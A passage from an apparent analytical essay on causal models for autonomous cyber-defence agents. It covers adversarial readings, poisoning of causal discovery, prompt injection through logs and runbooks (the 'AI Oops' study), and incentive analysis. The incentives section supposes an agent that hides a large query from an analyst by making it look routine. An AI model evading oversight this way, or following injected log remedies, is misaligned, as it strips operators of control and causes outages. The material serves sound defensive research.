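The do-calculus can treat S as one more variable. Every path from S to data loss passes through H, so once we know the type of machine, the site makes no further difference. Isolating a machine does not change its type either. Writing P* for probabilities at the branch, this gives

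P*(X=1 | do(I=i)) = Σ P(X=1 | do(I=i), H=h) P*(H=h), summed over h.

The first factor comes from the head-office trial and the second from the branch's inventory, so the branch needs no trial of its own. If 80% of machines at head office and 20% at the branch are workstations, the average effects are

- head office: 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 5 = 33 points;
- branch: 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 5 = 12 points.

An agent that used the head-office average at the branch would overestimate the benefit almost threefold. Suppose isolating a machine causes disruption as bad as a 20-point rise in the probability of data loss. An agent that relied on each site's average would then isolate every infected machine at head office and none at the branch. It would do better to isolate the infected workstations and leave the servers connected at both sites. That rule depends only on the effect of isolation on each type of machine,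 which is the same at every site.

Suppose the branch also has older firewalls, which let some data out after isolation. S then points to X as well, and the calculus gives no formula for the branch, which has to run its own trial. If the analyst doesn't know about the firewalls and leaves out the arrow, the calculus still gives a formula, but the resulting figure of 12 points is wrong. Kostin and colleagues note that no amount of data from the old setting alone can show whether a relationship will hold in the new one.

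When an exact answer is impossible, a range may still be useful. Park and Lee derive bounds on the rewards of actions in a new environment and use them to discard actions before the agent tries anything. For example, if a third site has the same two types of machine in unknown proportions, isolation there will cut losses by 5 to 40 points on average. If an alternative is known to cut them by at least 45, isolation is not worth trying for that purpose. Their guarantee on the reward lost while learning holds only if the bounds are valid.

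### The dispute over causal predictors

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested whether predictors work better in new domains when they use only the causes of the target, as the stability of causal mechanisms would suggest. The 16 tasks included predicting diabetes, income and deaths in hospital. In every task, models that used all the available features were more accurate in the new domain than models restricted to causal features. Their accuracy also fell no further between domains. Even adding consequences of the target, such as high blood pressure for diabetes, helped.

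Nastl and Hardt consider this consistent with the theory, which concerns the worst case. The causal predictor has the smallest worst-case error under arbitrary shifts in the features, provided that the model includes every direct cause and the target's own mechanism stays the same. Under a mild shift, another predictor can be much better. They argue that real datasets of this kind seldom meet the theory's assumptions, and that proponents of causal methods should produce some where these methods succeed.

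One reply is that the supposedly causal features were not stable. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, examined three of the datasets with the largest gaps. The relationship with the target changed most for many features labelled causal, while it barely changed for many others. They infer that the labels were wrong or that there were unmeasured confounders. In their own simulation, the causal predictor did worse than the alternative when the other features kept their relationship with the target, and better when that relationship reversed. This explains the results but gives a designer little help, because nobody can measure which relationships have changed until data from the new domain arrive.

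*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) attributes distribution shift to hidden confounders. If a hidden cause of both the features and the target becomes more common, the relationship between features and target changes even though every mechanism stays the same. In the paper's simulation, the target rises with a feature within each environment, but a model trained on the pooled data learns that the target falls as the feature rises. Adding a feature that carries information about the hidden cause improves the predictions, even if that feature has no effect on the target.

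Reddy and colleagues later reported the accuracy of five methods in new domains, using Nastl and Hardt's three feature sets. One of these sets, the "arguably causal" features, includes features whose causal role is plausible but uncertain.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Simple neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
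| Group DRO (minimises the worst group's error) | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM (seeks stable relationships) | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx (seeks equal errors across environments) | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

Most of the gain came from adding the arguably causal features. Adding the rest changed accuracy little, and slightly lowered it for three of the five methods. The strict selection may therefore have done badly largely because it left out real causes. But IRM and VREx, which are designed to find relationships that hold everywhere, did worse than ordinary training with every selection of features.

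Another reply is that the tests were too easy. A spurious correlation helps prediction in the training data but does not hold elsewhere. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that many popular benchmarks contain no shift that would make such a correlation harmful, so they cannot show the benefit of ignoring it. Average accuracy can also hide failures. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports coherent groups of examples within standard benchmarks for which the usual link between accuracy in the old domain and in the new one did not hold.

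Causal predictors outperform ordinary models when experimenters deliberately reverse a correlation. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a simulation in which shape determined the label and colour was only correlated with it. Colour matched the label 98% of the time in training and mismatched it 98% of the time in the test. An ordinary model's accuracy fell to 14%, while a model that used only shape, which the experimenters had specified as the causal feature, stayed near 85%.

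Without that knowledge, the gains are smaller. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) tested a method that must infer the structure itself, using coloured images of digits. The method chose the right structure in 92% of runs. After the correlation reversed, it scored 45.2%, well above the 27.2% for ordinary training but below the 50% or so expected from guessing between the task's two classes. IRM, which enforced the stability implied by the wrong structure, scored below ordinary training.

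Results on real shifts are less dramatic. *CAFE* (2026) uses an approximate causal graph to guide the building of new features without excluding non-causal ones. On US data, it kept 91.4% to 95.2% of its performance when the state or year changed. In two of the three shifts, a rival method based on correlations did worse than the raw features.

A few records from the new domain can help a team choose among candidate models. Kostin and colleagues study linear models trained on plentiful old data, each using a different set of features that might be stable. They prove that, up to constant factors, a team with n new records can exploit the best of k candidates if that candidate's error is at least log(k)/n lower than the others'. If the gap is smaller, no method can do so reliably. Larger shifts produce larger gaps, so causal knowledge is most useful when the shift is large.

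All these studies measure prediction. A predictor that uses every feature can generalise well and still be no guide to which action to take.

### What C-MADF's evaluation measured

C-MADF's evaluation also tests prediction. Zhang and colleagues used CICIoT2023, a public dataset of normal traffic and attacks recorded on internet-connected devices in a laboratory. They reduced the labels to "attack" or "benign" and compared C-MADF with three intrusion detectors that had the same data, and with versions of C-MADF that had one part removed. Precision is the share of flagged records that are attacks, recall is the share of attacks flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign records flagged. The figures are averages over three random seeds.

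| System | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-MADF | 0.997 | 0.961 | 1.8% |
| Hybrid Weighted-XGBoost | 0.985 | 0.941 | 8.4% |
| BiLSTM IDS | 0.982 | 0.915 | 9.7% |
| DUGAT-LSTM | 0.979 | 0.905 | 11.2% |
| C-MADF without the causal model | 0.903 | 0.959 | 59.4% |
| C-MADF without the Red-Team policy | 0.963 | 0.963 | 21.2% |
| C-MADF without the Blue-Team policy | 0.957 | 0.972 | 25.1% |

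C-MADF did best on precision and false positives. Zhang and colleagues put related records in the same split, so the test did not simply repeat the training scenarios. But they report only that the standard deviation across seeds was below 0.02 for every measure, and a deviation near 0.02 would be larger than the 1.8% figure.

Removing the causal model raised the system's false-positive rate to 59.4%, far above the 8.4% to 11.2% of the three ordinary detectors, which also have no causal model. The system's other parts were probably designed to work with the causal model and failed without it. If so, the 59.4% is weak evidence of how much causal structure would add to a well-designed system.

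The test also did not score the consequences of actions. A false positive counted as an error whether it would have led the agent to run another scan or to isolate a power-grid controller. The results do not include how often the agent caused an outage, how much data it saved or whether it gathered the right evidence before acting.

The proportion of attacks matters as well. Zhang and colleagues do not give it, but each row of the table implies it. If π is the share of records that are attacks, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

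precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

Solving for π gives an attack share of 85% to 86% in all seven rows, so a program that flagged every record would have a precision of about 0.85.

Real networks have far fewer attacks. If C-MADF kept the same recall and false-positive rate on 100,000 records of which 100 were attacks, it would flag about 96 of the attacks and 1,798 of the benign records. Its precision would fall from 99.7% to about 5%, meaning about 19 in 20 alarms would be false. The strongest of the three detectors would do worse, at about 1%. These projections are calculated from the published figures; Zhang and colleagues do not report them.

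This is the mildest kind of shift because only a background frequency changes, yet precision still falls from nearly perfect to poor. Zhang and colleagues did not test C-MADF on a network that had changed since training. They acknowledge that a single laboratory benchmark cannot establish how C-MADF would perform in operation, and they recommend testing it on production logs and counting the unnecessary interventions it avoids.

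### Relearning after a change

Zhang and colleagues plan to handle drift by re-estimating the causal graph. They suggest doing this weekly for stable industrial networks, and daily or after particular events for office networks that change quickly. A monitor compares recent data with older data and triggers an extra update if the difference exceeds a threshold.

How quickly a monitor detects a change depends little on how dangerous the change is. Suppose the company logs the state of the server once an hour and treats the records as independent. The new backup schedule raises the share of records with heavy traffic from 10.9% to 60.4%, which is obvious within a day or two. The slow malware lowers that share from 10.9% to 10%. A standard test at the 5% level needs about 4,600 records, or more than six months of logging, for an even chance of detecting the drop.

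The agent's behaviour makes the slow malware harder to recognise. The agent scans only after heavy traffic, so it never scans an infected server whose traffic is light. Malware is as common as before, but the share of scans that find it drops from 9.2% to 1%, and the company now loses data on 0.9% of occasions. A monitor could notice the drop in detections within weeks, but the natural interpretation is that attacks have become rarer.

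An agent that works well can also produce data that no longer supports its own model. In the original server model, an agent with an error-free scan isolates the server whenever it finds malware, so no data loss occurs. From that data, the PC algorithm would delete both arrows into data loss, as it did with the operators' logs, and an agent using the relearned graph would have no reason to isolate the server. C-MADF stores the outcomes of its decisions for later training, so a team that uses it needs to record which policy chose each action and treat that policy as part of what produced the data.

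Old records slow the correction. If the algorithm learns from the last 90 days, then a week after a change only 8% of its data come from the new conditions. Pooling records from before and after the change can also create false arrows. If malware and backups both become more common at the same time, they are correlated in the pooled records although neither causes the other, and PC would connect them.

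Zhang and colleagues' safeguards against bad updates can also delay good ones. Their stability test for new graphs could reject a graph that correctly leads to different permissions. They also propose testing updates on known types of attack and normal activity, and falling back on conservative policies if performance drops. The slow malware would not be among the known types, and it is not obvious which policy is conservative for a server.

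A better remedy for the slow malware is to scan the server at random times, regardless of traffic. About 1% of scans during light traffic would find malware, so 300 such scans would have a 95% chance of finding it at least once. At one scan an hour, that takes less than two weeks. Random scans also cause very little disruption, unlike a new trial of isolation.

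## Adversarial inputs

An opponent alters the agent's evidence to change what the agent does, whereas a new backup schedule alters it by accident. In causal terms, an opponent intervenes on variables that the agent's model treats as passive evidence.

Suppose an opponent floods the server's outgoing connection with harmless traffic. This intervention, do(T=1), replaces the equation T = M or J and removes the arrow from malware to traffic. The alert then carries no information about malware, so P(M=1 | do(T=1)) is 1% instead of the 9.2% that heavy traffic used to indicate. An agent that follows the operators' rule still isolates the server and causes the outage, even if the opponent has no access to the firewall.

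C-MADF's agent would have to scan the server first, but a scan can be wrong. With the imperfect scan described earlier, the probability of malware after a positive result is 65% if the heavy traffic was ordinary, but only 15% if it was forged. An agent that does not know about the forgery will still use 65%. The opponent can also repeat the flood. The scan raises a false alarm on 5% of clean servers, so if its errors are independent, 14 floods give a better than even chance of at least one false alarm. The agent then isolates the clean server, using only permitted actions.

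An attacker can also leave the traffic alone and falsify only the measurement. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) models an attacker who shows the agent a false state close to the true one, while the next state and the reward still depend on the true state. We can add a variable R for the traffic reading to the server's graph, giving T → R → I. Setting R to 1 triggers an isolation, and setting it to 0 hides malware.

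An intruder would probably do this selectively. If the intruder suppresses the reading whenever malware is present, the equation becomes R = T and not M. High readings then come only from backups, so the operators' rule isolates the server on 9.9% of occasions, and never when it has malware. The reading is now misleading, rather than merely worthless as it would be if R were constant.

*CausalAdv* (2021) treats an attack as an extra mechanism in the causal model, with the true answer and the target's own parameters among its inputs. The agent's policy then becomes a cause of the evidence the agent sees, which logs from before the attack could not reveal. *Where and How to Attack?* (2023) narrows down what this mechanism can change. An attacker trying to fool a predictor must leave the predicted variable and its causes alone, because changing them would change the right answer. The attacker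 can change only the variable's effects and the other causes of those effects, which for malware are traffic and backups. If the agent's rule is "isolate when traffic is heavy, unless a backup is running", an attacker who keeps a backup running prevents the agent from isolating the server, and data loss rises from 0.1% to 1%.

### Three points of entry

Attackers can tamper with the current readings, the historical data the system learns its graph from, or the definitions of stages and variables. The mask invariant holds in all three cases because it does not depend on any data being true.

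| What the opponent changes | What still holds | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Current readings | The order of stages, the causal graph and the estimated effects of actions | The link between the recorded evidence and the server's condition |
| Historical data | The order of stages in whatever transition graph results | The causal graph, and with it the pruned list of actions, the certificates and the choice of required evidence |
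| Definitions | The agent still follows the arrows | The arrows no longer require the evidence the designers wanted |

### Forged readings

Outsiders can often influence current readings without breaking in, because servers log what visitors send them. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents that diagnose faults in three simulated online services. Using only public access, the attacker caused errors whose log entries contained a plausible but false explanation and a harmful remedy. The agents adopted the remedy in 90% of 180 trials (96% with GPT-4o and 84% with the more capable GPT-4.1). Newer models have since replaced both. Ten standard prompt injections, which try to override a model's instructions, all failed in the configuration that was easiest to attack. The false explanations probably worked better because they looked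 like part of the agent's job.

C-MADF works from numerical features and a fixed list of 18 actions, so a log entry could not make it take an action outside that list. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) also restrict a language model to a fixed list of actions, such as blocking an address, stopping a process or disabling a user. Separate code then builds the command. They note that an attacker can still influence which action is chosen and what it targets. That is enough to cause an outage, because the code checks that a target has the form of a network address but not that the address belongs to an attacker.

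False alerts can be harmful even when nobody has forged them. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, ran an automated attacker for two hours at a time in a network of 37 virtual machines. Defenders could shut machines down or cut them off from other parts of the network. The table gives the average total cost of the attack and the defence, with and without simulated office workers, whose normal activity roughly doubled the rate of false alerts.

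| Defender | Targeted attacker, no workers | Targeted attacker, workers | Exploring attacker, workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,904 | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Reacts to every alert | 4,721 | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Reinforcement learning | 6,307 | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| The same, trained with false and missing alerts | 3,214 | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| People | – | 2,956 | 2,875 |

Doing nothing led to smaller total losses against the targeted attacker than using any of the automated defenders. Most of the extra losses with workers present came from needless shutdowns. But the damage done by the attacker also rose for two of the three agents, and Nyberg and colleagues suggest that the attacker gained time while those agents dealt with false alerts. Training with false alerts helped a great deal. The five human participants were best at ignoring them, although an average over so few people is uncertain.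 Someone who forged alerts could do more harm by choosing the most valuable machines and the worst moments.

### Corrupted logs and definitions

A few false records can change the graph that causal discovery produces. In the earlier example of 200 records, both malware cases had heavy traffic. Adding two forged records that show malware with light traffic raises the p-value for the link from 0.012 to 0.06. At the 5% level, PC then deletes the line between malware and traffic, and C-MADF's causal test no longer requires a malware scan before containment.

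PC detects weaker dependence when it has more data, so longer logs make real links harder to remove but false ones easier to add. If 20,000 records match the server model exactly, adding ten records (0.05% of the data) that show malware and a backup together is enough to make PC link the two. In the four-variable example, this false link also destroys the collider at T, which PC used to direct the arrows, so all three true links lose their direction.

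*Detecting Adversarial Attacks in the Context of Bayesian Networks* also reports that a few contaminated cases can corrupt a typical small network. An opponent may not need to add any data, since *Deception by Omission* (2023) describes how withholding records can mislead causal discovery.

Robust statistics offers only partial protection. *Robust Learning of Fixed-Structure Bayesian Networks* (Cheng, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2016) gives an efficient method for learning a network's probabilities when an adversary has corrupted some of the records. The error grows almost in proportion to the corrupted share. *Robust Learning of Fixed-Structure Bayesian Networks in Nearly-Linear Time* (2021) studies a version of the problem in which the adversary can inspect the records, the true distribution and the algorithm before replacing that share with anything. But both methods take the graph as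 given. Corrupting 0.05% of the data barely changes a probability, but a mistake about an arrow can't be similarly small, because the arrow is either in the graph or not.

*Robust Causal Analysis of Linear Cyclic Systems With Hidden Confounders* (2024) tests robust estimates of causal effects on 200 random systems of five variables. The robust estimates were clearly better than the standard method's when up to 10% of the data was contaminated, but at 20% both had errors too large to be useful.

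Another defence is to inspect new data before learning from it. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in the Context of Bayesian Networks* describes a detection method with two layers. The first flags new data that would change the learned graph, and the second looks for slower attacks by finding records that conflict with the original model. The method would catch the ten records above, but it would also hold back genuine data after a real change in the network, so someone still has to tell an attack from a real change. Checking the graph with a randomised trial can help, provided the opponent cannot falsify the trial's results too.

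An attacker can change the definitions instead of the data. Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production* describes attacks that corrupt the runbooks (written response procedures) and incident histories that language-model agents consult. Other attacks flood the agent's knowledge base with documents that make it refuse to act. In C-MADF, the equivalent target is the ontology. If someone deletes traffic from the variables that justify containment, the algorithm no longer requires malware or backups either, and it permits the jump from alert to containment. The mask then enforces the altered rules perfectly. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting analysts extend the ontology, but a staged incident that fooled an analyst could then have the same result.

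An attacker could also target the causal arrows that experts supply. *PRCD-MAP* (2026) presents a method that learns how much to trust these arrows. In tests with 20 variables and 500 records, the method's score for telling true arrows from false ones stayed above 0.8 (chance is 0.5), even when the experimenters chose the errors in the supplied arrows to be as misleading as possible.

### The opponent that C-MADF assumes

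Zhang and colleagues call their opponent Shadow-Jitter and limit it in four ways:

- how much it can change the readings at any moment;
- what share of the telemetry channels it controls;
- how long it can delay a reading or how old a reading it can replay;
- how many false records it can add to the historical data, as a share of the total.

They also assume that at least one trustworthy channel always remains, and that the opponent cannot take over the whole network, tamper with C-MADF itself, break its encryption or rewrite all the historical data.

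These assumptions restrict an opponent less than they seem to. One trustworthy channel helps only if the agent knows which one it is. If four of five channels report the same false reading, a majority vote will choose it. The limit on historical data covers only added records, but the opponent may also drop live records. Live records later become historical data, so the opponent can still leave gaps in it. A small change in a reading can also cause a large change in behaviour if it moves the reading from just below the alarm level to just above it.

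Zhang and colleagues say that all their guarantees are relative to this bounded opponent, but none of the four limits appears in their theorems. Theorem 2, the bound applied earlier to the new backup schedule, instead uses the total variation distance between benign data before and after the manipulation. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any event. The false-positive rate is the probability of one such event, that the rule takes a disruptive action, so it cannot change by more than this distance, which proves the theorem.

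### Small changes and large distances

A small change to every reading can produce the largest possible distance. Suppose a sensor reports values on a grid of 0.00, 0.02, 0.04 and so on, and the opponent adds 0.01 to each. The new values are 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on, none of which is on the original grid. The probability that a reading is on the original grid therefore falls from 1 to 0, so the distance is 1 and the theorem allows the false-positive rate to change by up to 100 percentage points. The rate for an actual rule with a single alarm level might hardly change, but the theorem is not enough to prove that.

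Total variation suits a different opponent, one who can corrupt only a limited share of the samples but can change each of those by any amount, as *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) explains. If an opponent can rewrite 2% of benign readings, Theorem 2 guarantees that the false-positive rate rises by at most two percentage points, though a rise that large would more than double C-MADF's reported rate of 1.8%. Shadow-Jitter, however, may alter every reading on the channels it controls.

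The agent could make the bound useful again by adding noise to its readings. If the noise is drawn uniformly from a range 0.2 wide, the shift of 0.01 gives a distance of at most 0.05. But the noise also makes unaltered readings less precise. The distance also grows with the number of channels. If the opponent shifts 20 of them by 0.01 each and the agent adds independent noise to each, the distance is at most 0.64.

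Theorem 2 also says nothing about missed attacks, because it covers only benign data. An intruder who hides malware is outside its scope.

The experiments do not fill these gaps. Zhang and colleagues describe one chart as showing the response to Shadow-Jitter, but their tables do not show how error rates vary with the strength of manipulation, the share of channels affected, the delay or the amount of false historical data. They acknowledge that robustness to sustained data poisoning needs further study.

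### Checking one channel against another

A causal model can expose a forgery that leaves the rest of the evidence unchanged. In the server model, heavy traffic is impossible without malware or a backup. Forging heavy traffic makes a difference only when neither is present, so an agent with error-free information about both would detect every forgery that mattered. To make the agent isolate the server, the opponent would have to forge the scan result as well. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar check, which flags heavy traffic without matching process activity, but they expect it to filter out only unsophisticated manipulation.

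Such a check works only if the opponent cannot set both readings with one intervention. A server's traffic log and its malware scan may both depend on the server's own software, so an intruder who controls the server can falsify both. A network switch's traffic count does not depend on that software. Comparing the count with the server's log reveals a forged log entry, but not a real flood of junk traffic, because both devices would record the flood correctly. Designers can add the measuring devices to the causal graph to see which readings share a cause that an intruder might control.

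Authentication protects against only some adversarial inputs. In the system that Koutidis and colleagues built, the machines and the central manager prove their identities to each other, which prevents outsiders from sending records in a machine's name. But a compromised machine can still send false readings, and an uncompromised one can accurately log a misleading request. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore describes telemetry as a channel that an adversary can write to.

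For language-model agents, removing untrusted text works well. Pasquini and colleagues built a filter that removes the parts of telemetry that users can influence. It blocked their attacks without affecting the agents' normal performance, because agents rarely need that text to diagnose a fault. Koutidis and colleagues instead used a language model to screen log entries for hidden instructions. Detection rose from 25% to 94.5% of attacks, with one false alarm in 1,000 benign entries, but the median time per request rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. Placing a faster filter in front cut the median to 0.18 seconds, but only 58% of the attacks were detected. None of these filters would stop a forged measurement of heavy traffic, which contains no instructions and looks like any other measurement.

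### The cost of asking a person

Escalating doubtful cases to people uses their skill at recognising false alerts, but it takes time, during which malware can keep copying data. In the tests by Koutidis and colleagues, the system took 19 to 58 seconds to go from an alert to a proposed action, not including human review.

An opponent can also make the wait longer. Suppose an analyst can review 12 cases an hour and someone generates 24 ambiguous ones an hour. After two hours, a new case has 24 others ahead of it and waits another two hours. To prevent overload, Zhang and colleagues suggest a "fatigue budget", which limits how many cases reach each analyst in a given period. The system would group related cases and put the riskiest first, based on how much the policies disagree, how important the machine is and how long the problem has lasted. Decoys would then have to look serious, but forged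 readings can make them look that way. C-MADF's two policies also receive the same telemetry, so a convincing forgery may lead both to the same wrong action, in which case no analyst is asked.

### What an opponent who knows the graph can choose

The mask prevents an opponent from making the agent take a forbidden action, but the opponent can still influence which permitted action it takes and when. An opponent who knows the graph can tell which readings to falsify. Suppose the agent isolates the server only if traffic is heavy and a scan finds malware. The opponent has to control both readings to cause a needless isolation, but needs to control only one of them to prevent a necessary isolation. Requiring more evidence therefore makes needless isolations harder to cause and necessary isolations easier to prevent.

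The fixed order of stages also helps an intruder. The agent cannot isolate the server until it has finished gathering evidence, so the intruder knows there will be time to copy some data first. Because C-MADF's transition graph does not let the agent return to an earlier stage, one scan falsified to look clean can close the investigation until another alert starts a new one. Scanning at random times prevents the intruder from hiding by keeping traffic low, but the intruder can still falsify the scan.

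A designer could instead let either sign justify isolation. An opponent would then need only one false reading to cause an outage, but would have to suppress both signs to hide malware. The better choice depends on how much damage hidden malware does compared with an outage. With the figures used earlier, an opponent who always prevents isolation does ten times as much damage as one who always provokes it.

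## Whether limits on actions bound a capable agent

An opponent can steer an agent towards a harmful permitted action, but a capable agent may also find one by itself. Suppose a company's response agent looks after 10,000 machines on its network. When an alert arrives, the mask permits only one action, which is to collect evidence. The agent asks every machine for its recent logs at once. Each machine sends back 50 megabytes over a shared link that carries 10 gigabits a second, so the replies fill the link for almost seven minutes and the company's network goes down. The transition graph permits this because the agent has made a single move, from alert to evidence.

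C-MADF's design may even train its Blue-Team policy to request everything at once. The policy receives a small penalty for each step, and the acyclic transition graph allows only one visit to the evidence stage in each investigation.

### The case for trusting permitted actions

Someone who trusts the mask could argue as follows:

1. The causal model contains every variable that matters.
2. The listed actions are the agent's only influence on the world.
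3. If each step is harmless, every sequence of steps is harmless.
4. The limits stay fixed while the agent improves.
5. Therefore, if the model shows that each permitted action is harmless, the agent can never do harm, however capable it becomes.

The argument is attractive because it assumes nothing about the agent's goals or intelligence. But each of the four premises is doubtful.

The server model has no variable for the load on the link and no path from a scan to an outage, so the do-calculus would classify collecting evidence as harmless. Bareinboim and colleagues distinguish the environment's actual SCM from the causal diagram the agent works with, and note that the literature mostly assumes the two match.

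The best reply is that a model can leave out most of the world, because it needs only the paths from permitted actions to the harms the company has named. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, ask for roughly this kind of model, one that covers every effect relevant to the safety requirement and, where feasible, errs on the side of caution. A cautious designer would draw an arrow from collecting evidence to an outage until somebody had shown that there was no such effect. That arrow would have prompted someone to ask whether collecting evidence could cause an outage, but the answer depends on how many hosts are queried, and the same arrow covers a query to one host and a query to 10,000. Accurate past predictions would not settle the question either. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, argues that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish safety.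 If nobody had ever queried more than 50 hosts at once, a model could fit the logs perfectly and still be wrong about 10,000.

The premise about the agent's influence fails because "collect evidence" lets the agent choose which hosts to query, how much to ask for and when. The explanation it attaches to an escalated case may also persuade an analyst to do something the mask would have blocked. A designer can fix the size and targets of each query in code and show analysts the raw evidence in a set format. This works well for the queries, but it cannot remove the agent's influence on analysts, because escalation is only useful if it affects what they do.

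A single query occupies the link for 0.04 seconds, which is harmless, but the total load from a sequence of queries can be harmful. The same is true of filling a disk or using up analysts' time. The premise becomes true if "harmless" describes the state in which a step leaves the system, as it does for the shield on the water tank, which permits or blocks the same action depending on the water level. The proof by induction then works again for the link, provided somebody has included its load in the state.

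The last premise is partly true. The mask invariant holds for every policy, so no improvement in the agent can break it. But some permitted behaviour is harmful, and a better agent may be more likely to find it. A policy that queries a few hosts at random might run for years without overloading the link, while one trained to finish quickly would overload it in the first week. Dalrymple and colleagues use Goodhart's law to make the general point that a measure which tracks harm well in normal conditions can stop doing so once a system optimises against it. The safety requirement therefore has to be more accurate when the optimiser is stronger.

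C-MADF's limits change because the system relearns its causal graph partly from the results of its own actions. A team can freeze the graph or review each change to it, but the limits will then lag behind changes in the network.

### Repairing the evidence query

Three kinds of repair would have kept the network up.

| Repair | In the example | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | At most 50 hosts every ten seconds | Replies have a known maximum size, and the rest of the link's traffic leaves enough room |
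| Resource term | Each query uses up part of a shared allowance of link capacity | The charge matches the capacity actually used |
| Limit on reachable outcomes | The next batch waits if it could push the link above 80% of capacity | The model of the link is right, and somebody has named this outcome |

The rate limit is the easiest to enforce. It keeps average use to a fifth of the link, but it stretches the collection to 33 minutes, which gives an intruder more time to act. Because C-MADF's agent visits the evidence stage only once, the code that carries out the action would have to split the collection into batches. The limit also applies to each agent separately, so five agents with the same limit could together fill the link.

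A shared allowance solves that problem. In the resource-aware models described earlier, whether an action is available can depend on every agent's remaining resources. But Chakraborty and colleagues' formal definition only subtracts resources. Link capacity becomes free again when a transfer ends, so a designer would have to add a rule that returns it.

Both repairs cover only the actions that somebody has put a limit or a charge on. If blocking one connection diverts heavy traffic onto the shared link, neither a limit on queries nor a charge for them will help. A limit on reachable outcomes covers every route in the model that leads to an overloaded link, but it does not cover harms nobody thought of, such as an old industrial controller that crashes when the agent queries it.

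### What the agent has reason to influence

Causal analysis can also show what an agent stands to gain by influencing a variable, which a list of permitted actions cannot show. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) does this with causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs where some nodes are the agent's decisions and others are utilities, the quantities it maximises. An arrow from a variable into a decision means the agent knows that variable's value when it decides.

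The main concept is the instrumental control incentive. An agent has this incentive for a variable if, under every optimal policy, expected utility could change if the variable behaved as though the agent had made a different decision while the decision's other effects stayed the same. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision allows such an incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision, through the variable, to a utility. The absence of a path therefore rules out the incentive whatever the model's equations are, but when there is a path, whether the incentive exists depends on those equations.

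Their example is a system that recommends posts and earns utility from clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect the clicks, so the system has an incentive to change the user's opinions. The remedy is to reward the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The causal path through opinions then no longer reaches the utility. This works only if the predictions leave out the effect of earlier posts on the user.

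For the evidence query, suppose that an analyst who notices an unusually large query may stop it. The diagram then has these paths:

```
hosts queried → evidence → reward
hosts queried → analyst's attention → evidence → reward
hosts queried → link load → network outage
```

The agent has a reason to collect evidence, and it may also have a reason to keep the analyst from noticing, for example by making the query look routine. It causes an outage even though it has no incentive to, because no path leads from the outage to the reward. Everitt and colleagues state that their concept excludes such side effects, so a designer who looked only for dangerous incentives would have missed the problem.

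If the designer subtracts a penalty for outages from the reward, the last path also reaches the reward. The agent then has an incentive to control outages, and this one is welcome because the agent gets more reward by preventing them. The criterion does not distinguish between good and bad incentives or measure their strength, and it requires a correct causal graph.

### Taking a path out of the objective

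A penalty suits outages because everyone agrees that they are bad. It suits the analyst's attention less well, since nobody can write down how attentive an analyst should be to each query. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a variable "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately. They leave the environment and the list of actions alone and change what the agent maximises:

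1. The designer chooses a default action, such as querying one host.
2. The designer works out how the delicate variable would develop after the default action.
3. The training procedure scores every other action as though the delicate variable had developed that way, but counts all the action's other effects.

This cuts the diagram's arrow from the hosts queried to the analyst's attention whenever the system computes the agent's score. The real query may still attract or escape the analyst's attention, but influencing that attention does not raise the agent's score.

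Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The modified agent computes its reward as though the person were still on the path, so it has no incentive to push and goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the modified agent adapts and takes the short path.

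The method requires a causal graph, a default action, a way to observe the delicate variable and a decision about what counts as delicate. When effects take several steps, experiments cannot in general identify the part of an effect that travels along chosen paths, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions. The delicate variable must also be "stable", meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. In a simulated recommendation system, removing the incentive slowed the drift in users' preferences with no real loss of accuracy. Preferences still drifted because users grew more interested in whatever the system showed them, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

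Cutting the wrong path can be dangerous. If the designer treated the network outage as delicate, the score would no longer include the penalty for causing an outage, and the agent would again have no reason to limit its queries.

### What a capable agent must have learned

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a result that might seem to tie capable agents more firmly to causal graphs. It considers an agent that makes one decision, with a known utility, in an environment that can change. Each change alters a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable, such as fixing it at a value, and the agent knows which change has occurred. If the agent decides optimally after every such change and every random mixture of changes, then for almost all environments its decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables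 that affect its utility.

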